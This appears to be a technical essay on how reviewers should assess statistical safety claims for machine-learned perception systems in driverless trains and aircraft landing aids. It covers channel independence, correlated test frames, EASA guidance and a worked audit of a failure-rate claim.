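*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies on redundancy to meet a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The design has three modules with two camera channels each, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so a false alarm in any of the six channels can stop it.

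In the worked example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of them. Obstacles or badly degraded images occur twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour. For one module this gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵). For all three modules together it gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times better than the target, from channels that each overlook one obstacle in 25.

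The result depends on the independence of all six channels. Gleirscher and colleagues assume independence between the modules because the networks are trained differently and the conventional software differs too. They propose testing for it within each module. For every image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a χ² test, a standard test for association, checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are, the paper concludes that the channels' misses are independent as well.

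Two channels can rely on unrelated pixels and still fail together. One may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its colour, and both may miss a grey boulder in haze. Conversely, two good detectors should both rely on pixels from the obstacle, so the pixels they use ought to be related when they are right. Passing the χ² test would also be weak evidence of independence, because the test can miss a dependence when there are too few images. A table of how often each channel missed the obstacle, and how often both did, would give direct evidence of whether their failures are independent.

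If the three modules are independent of one another, the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.23 between the two channels in each module and still meet its target. At 0.58, the value for separately trained networks on letters, a module would miss 2.4% of obstacles and the system's miss rate would be eleven times its target.

It can tolerate much less between modules. If one module in the example misses an obstacle, each of the others may miss it no more than about 2.7% of the time. Put another way, the target allows only one obstacle in 830,000 to be of a kind that all six cameras miss. Fog and snow could cause such misses, but Gleirscher and colleagues exclude them from the analysis because they expect at least one channel to detect that its images show no discernible shapes, after which the train stops. This is plausible for dense fog, but light haze or low sun may hide an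 obstacle from every camera while leaving images that look usable.

They also note that EN 50129, a European railway safety standard, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certifying under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors left over from machine learning. The independence claim would then fall under different rules but still need the same evidence.

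### Redundant points within one image

Some systems get redundancy from a single image. The landing monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* estimates the positions of a runway's four corners and finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit them best. It raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch is larger than the predicted uncertainties can explain.

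Four corners give eight image coordinates, and estimating the aircraft's position and orientation uses up six degrees of freedom. That leaves only two for the check, which therefore misses any error that looks like a different position or orientation. For example, if all four corners shift by a few pixels in the same direction, the result looks almost exactly like a slightly different camera angle.

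The paper states this limit but does not measure it. Its fault test moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, an error that no aircraft position could produce, and the monitor clearly separated these cases from normal ones. A more demanding test would use the network's own large errors on unfamiliar runways and count how many the monitor detects.

### How much joint testing shows that channels fail independently

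Berk and colleagues conclude that redundancy shifts the problem to showing that the correlation between sensors is low, which they expect to take more testing than checking the sensors individually. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much testing this takes. For two channels to meet the target p_tol together, each must fail with probability √p_tol, and their correlation must be about as small. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. Showing that the correlation is below √p_tol therefore takes at least 2.7/p_tol trials, compared with 3/p_tol for testing the complete system directly, so redundancy saves almost no testing.

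A simple count gives the same answer. Suppose both channels go through n encounters together and the camera fails with probability p, or about np times. If the lidar succeeds every time the camera fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(np) on the lidar's failure probability given a camera failure. Multiplying by p bounds the probability of joint failure at 3/n, the same bound that n failure-free tests of the complete system would give.

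The only way to do better is to collect camera failures faster than ordinary driving produces them. If the camera fails in one encounter in a thousand, ordinary driving takes 3 million encounters to produce 3,000 failures. A developer who deliberately drives into low sun and fog, or stages difficult obstacles, could collect them much faster and then test the lidar on each. If the lidar failed on none of them, the joint rate would be below 10⁻⁶. Tests of satellite receivers similarly simulate faults 800 times more often than they occur. But standards specify how often satellites fail and in what way, whereas nobody knows the true mix of camera failures. If the collection contains too much low sun and too little fog, and fog also affects the lidar, the bound on the joint rate will be too low.

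Looking for disagreements between the two channels is no substitute either, because when both miss a pedestrian they agree, and nothing in the log marks the event. Disagreements are easy to find without labels, but they show only how often one channel fails alone.

Sorting the tests by weather can make an independence claim more credible. Suppose two channels each fail in 0.1% of encounters in clear weather and 10% in fog, fog accounts for 1% of encounters, and the failures are independent within each kind of weather. Each channel then fails in about 0.2% of all encounters, and multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The true joint rate is about 10⁻⁴, 25 times higher, because both channels fail more often in fog. If the applicant asks for approval in clear weather only, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶ and multiplying is correct. The applicant still has to show independence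 within clear weather, using encounters from many days and places, because joint failures will last as long as their cause does.

For a modest target, the applicant can test the complete system instead of showing that its channels are independent. Suppose each of two channels misses 5% of obstacles and the target for the system is 1%. A single channel has practically no chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. Two independent channels together miss 0.25% of obstacles and have a 47% chance of passing this test. If their correlation is 0.1, they miss 0.7% and have an 11% chance of passing. Correlation makes the system less likely to pass, but if it passes, the claim is valid whether or not the channels are independent.

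## Reviewing an independence claim in a safety case

An applicant who reports a failure rate also claims, explicitly or not, that the test contained a certain number of independent trials. The reviewer has to check that number because the rules give little help with it. European guidance on machine learning in aviation has objectives for the independence and representativeness of test data, but its objectives on data and model verification set no sample size and don't mention correlated frames.

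### What the rules ask for

EASA's concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications (Issue 02) covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It lists objectives and, for most of them, the means of compliance EASA expects.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set data quality requirements, including "the level of independence between the training, validation and test data sets" |
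| DM-06 | "distribute the data into three separate data sets" that meet those requirements |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements, including completeness and representativeness |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between performance in development and in operation |
| LM-09 | Evaluate the trained model on the test data and document the result |
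| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" |

Independence in DA-04 and DM-06 means separation between the data sets. For safety-related applications, the test set should have "no common data point with the training and validation data", though EASA may accept some common data for less critical applications. Neighbouring video frames are different data points, so a developer can comply with the quoted wording by shuffling the frames of a video into the three sets, but nearly every test frame then has a near-duplicate in the training data.

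The explanation of representativeness comes closer to the problem. The data should be "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". No video recording literally meets this condition, and EASA does not explain how to correct for the difference. The statistical tests it suggests for comparing distributions also assume independent samples. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, rejects a set of 200,000 frames if its cumulative distribution is off by more than about 0.3 percentage points anywhere. But the time of day hardly changes during a landing approach, so 400 approaches supply only about 400 independent samples of it. Chance deviations of four points are normal with that many samples, so the test would reject even a perfectly representative set.

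One suggested method for checking a dataset's completeness divides the operating conditions into boxes and counts the data points in each. A box with 2,000 frames looks well covered, but the frames may all come from a single approach, so the reviewer should ask how many approaches and sites each box contains.

The generalisation bounds in LM-04 also assume that data points are drawn independently. For a family of networks with a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of one million, trained on 100 million examples, the formula in the concept paper allows a generalisation gap of about 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points instead to bounds from the testing phase. These require a large test set, but EASA does not specify how large.

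Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that how to meet the objectives remains an open question because EASA does not specify tools and processes. EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds more AI techniques and more advanced automation, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August 2026.

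The aviation standard for developing such systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has been delayed repeatedly. Thomas and Conrad mention a planned release at the end of 2024. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An applicant therefore cannot yet claim compliance with a published version.

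For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function performs too poorly, without anything having broken. It requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each hazard but leaves the developer to define them. Thomas and Conrad explain that ISO/PAS 8800 complements it by addressing insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, but sets no pass mark for performance. Under ISO 21448 and UL 4600, the developer therefore chooses the statistics and must justify them to the reviewer.

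### The trial, the failure event and the source of n

The reviewer first checks whether the claim and the safety target use the same units. If the target is per approach and the claim is per frame, the conversion depends on how long failures last, and the applicant has to justify the assumed duration. The failure definition should appear in a test plan written before the test. A limit of 10 metres in a test whose largest error was 9.8 metres suggests that somebody chose the limit after the test. The definition should also include a rule for counting frames where the system produced no output.

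The reviewer then checks n against the recordings. Two million frames at 20 per second last about 28 hours, so the flight log should include about 28 hours with a runway in view. If it includes fewer, some of the frames may be copies. EASA accepts rotated, flipped or cropped images to fill gaps in a data set, but an altered copy of an approach does not count as another independent trial. The applicant should also list every recording left out of the analysis and explain why.

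A reviewer can quickly check whether the applicant counted frames as independent trials by repeating the analysis with every second frame. If the interval around an error rate becomes about 41% wider, or the upper bound from a test with no errors doubles, the applicant treated the frames as independent. When errors persist for many frames, a correct interval hardly changes. Treating frames as independent also makes the interval shrink when the frame rate rises.

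### The error series and its autocorrelation time

The applicant should provide the time-stamped error series itself and an autocorrelation plot covering nearly the full length of a recording. A plot that ends at one second cannot reveal errors that last ten seconds. If the curve settles below zero at long lags, the applicant has probably subtracted each recording's own mean instead of the mean common to all recordings. A second peak may mean that a test vehicle drove the same circuit repeatedly.

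An applicant cannot estimate τ for the failure event from a test without failures. An applicant who reports a value must have computed it from near misses, error magnitudes or an earlier version of the system, and should say which.

The value of τ should come with its unit, its convention (full or halved), the window used and an upper limit. An estimate of 40 frames with a relative standard error of 50% is compatible with a true value above 70, which would cut the effective sample size almost in half. A τ that is comparable to the length of the recordings, such as 40 seconds from 90-second approaches, or that keeps growing as the window widens, indicates that the recordings are too short to measure it. The conservative choice is then to count each recording once.

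### Groups and the bound

To check for shared causes, the reviewer needs the number of trials and failures for each site, day and camera. If most of the failures come from one site, the average failure rate is a poor guide to that site and to all the others, and the reviewer should ask for separate rates. An uneven spread of trials across sites can also make the average less certain. Suppose 600 of 1,000 approaches took place at the applicant's home runway and the rest were split equally among 20 other runways. Differences between runways then add as much variance to the average as they would in a test with only 2.7 equally used runways.

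The applicant should calculate the standard error three times, grouping the trials by recording, then by site, then by day. If the standard error grows from one grouping to the next, the recordings probably share a cause of error that the narrower grouping did not account for. If there are fewer than about 30 groups, the reviewer should reject any confidence interval based on the normal approximation.

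The reviewer asks which assumptions the bound needs and where each input came from. A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate the mean burst length L or the within-group correlation r, so the reviewer has reason to send the claim back if either value is given without a source. The stated confidence should also apply jointly to all the claims the safety case relies on, not to each one separately.

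### Model changes and reuse of the test set

The network in the aircraft has to be the one that passed the test. Obvious warning signs are a version number that differs between the test report and the installed software, and the phrase "minor retraining". Converting a trained network for the flight computer can also alter it, so EASA wants applicants to validate every conversion or optimisation (objective IMP-04), verify that none has harmed the network's properties (IMP-06) and evaluate the converted network on the test data (IMP-08). EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

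Rerunning the converted network on the old recordings is easy, but it is a fair check only if the system did not influence what the camera saw. If the system steered the aircraft during the test, a different output would have led to different images.

Repeated use of the test set is harder to detect. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the performance guarantees unless it is carefully controlled. Suppose developers run ten versions on the same recordings and submit one that has no failures. If every version fails at exactly the permitted rate and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%.

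Suppose ten versions of a network are tested on the same recordings. If the developers learn only whether each version passed, the applicant can correct for the repeated testing by dividing the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the rule of three's factor from 3.0 to 5.3. If the developers look at the failures and retrain the network to remove them, this correction no longer works, because the recordings have in effect become training data. EASA notes that such iterations may require a new independent test set. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every version that ran on the test recordings and of everyone who saw the results.

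### An audit of two million clean frames

In this invented example, a camera system guides a pilot to the runway. A frame counts as a failure if its sideways error is above ten metres, and the safety assessment allows failures in at most 1% of approaches. The applicant reports two million frames without a failure and concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. An approach has 2,000 frames, so fewer than 0.3% of approaches would contain a failure. The applicant supports the claim that frames are independent with a plot in which the autocorrelation of the sideways error falls to zero within half a second and then stays slightly negative.

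The plot already contradicts the calculation. At 20 frames per second, half a second is ten frames, so neighbouring frames are not independent. The negative values at long lags suggest that the applicant subtracted each approach's own mean. When the reviewer recomputes the curve around a common mean, it levels off at 0.4 until the end of the approach. Errors can therefore persist for a whole approach, so the reviewer counts each approach as one trial. The log's 1,000 approaches give a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. This equals the applicant's figure because both calculations use the same amount of flying, but the new one requires no assumption about frames within an approach.

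The first reduction in n comes from how the approaches were produced. Of the 1,000 approaches, 250 are brightened or darkened copies of others. The remaining 750 give a bound of 0.4%.

These 750 approaches come from 15 runways, with 50 at each, and from many days. The reviewer estimates the within-group correlation, r, from an earlier version of the network, which the developers had run on the recordings from ten of the runways. That version failed in 30 of 500 approaches, and ten of those failures were at a single runway, which gives an r of about 0.05. With this value, the beta-binomial model raises the bound to 0.8%, which still meets the target.

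But ten runways give only a rough estimate of r. Its 97.5% upper confidence limit is about 0.2 if the runways' failure rates are close to normally distributed, which is doubtful for rates this uneven. Using 0.2 for r and allowing another 2.5% chance of error in the bound itself keeps the overall confidence at 95% and gives a bound of 2.2%.

One check supports the applicant's case. After the test, the developers converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic and reran it on all the recordings. No output moved by more than 4 centimetres, and the largest sideways error in the test had been 8.9 metres, so the conversion caused no failures.

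The last check weakens the claim most. The developers had studied the earlier version's 30 failures before they retrained the network, so the ten runways no longer provide an independent test. Nobody had opened the recordings from the other five runways before the final test, and the bound from their 250 approaches is 6.7%.

| Check | Trials that remain | Upper bound on the share of approaches with a failure |
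|---|---|---|
| Claim as submitted | 2,000,000 frames | 0.3% |
| Trial and autocorrelation | 1,000 approaches | 0.3% |
| Source of n | 750 approaches | 0.4% |
| Groups, with r = 0.05 | 750 approaches at 15 runways | 0.8% |
| Uncertainty in r | 750 approaches at 15 runways | 2.2% |
| Reuse of the test set | 250 approaches at 5 runways | 6.7% |

The applicant can claim only that fewer than 6.7% of approaches to runways like these five would contain a failure in the weather of the test flights. The claim is also limited to the camera on the test aircraft, because the applicant didn't test another.

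The reviewer should reject the claim of 1%, but the applicant can still support it with more testing. Under the same assumptions, the applicant would need tests without a failure at 29 more unseen runways with 50 approaches at each, or at 59 more with ten at each. The second plan needs 590 approaches instead of 1,450, although flying to about twice as many runways may cost more.

### Statistical or process evidence

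Conventional software can be approved without a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, software whose failure could do more harm has to meet more objectives for reviews, tracing and testing. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also prescribes development methods for software instead of failure rates. Engineers disagree about whether learned perception can be approved this way, with test statistics as supporting evidence, or whether approval has to be based on a measured failure rate.

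Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues take the process route in *Runway Sign Classifier*. They argue that their system, which reads airport signs, meets the objectives for the medium assurance level C. Two networks with different architectures run in parallel, and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. Different people developed the two networks, using different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. Because of this redundancy, each network has to meet only the lower level D. A traceability tool links every image to written requirements for airports, weather, time of day and camera position.

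One reason for relying mainly on such evidence is that testing cannot verify the strictest targets, such as 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Another is that reviewing the data can expose a gap, such as a lack of images with snow, before it causes a failure.

Those who want a measured failure rate can reply that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so a developer can complete every review and still have a network that fails too often. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's view that the main challenge is guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has not seen. Whether it will is a statistical question that careful development alone does not answer.

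The sign classifier's monitor detects only disagreements between the two networks, so it misses a sign that both misread in the same way. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on different images still shared many errors. The traceability tool can confirm that there are images from each of the three required airports, but those images still form only three groups.

The statistics in process evidence also need checking. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold from the overlap between the two networks' boxes. They report a mean overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but overlap is always between 0 and 1, so with that mean the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.47.

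Thomas and Conrad take a middle position for railways. They expect data checks and detailed tests to provide only a low level of assurance for a single learned component, so most safety-critical systems would also need safeguards such as redundant components and monitoring during operation. They recommend explicitly managing the uncertainty of each argument in the safety case, because few are simply true or false.

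The evidence a reviewer should require probably depends on the target failure rate. For a limit of 1% per approach or per demand, a few hundred independent trials can support the claim, and an applicant who offers only evidence about the development process should have to explain why there was no such test. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, direct testing cannot support the claim, so the case has to rest largely on the system's architecture and on how its developers worked. A test can still overturn such a case, since a system that fails in 5% of approaches is unsafe however well its developers documented their work.

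The statistics also depend on process evidence. In the audit, the reduction from 750 approaches to 250 was based on a record of who had seen which recordings. Without that record, the reviewer could not have accepted even the 6.7% figure.
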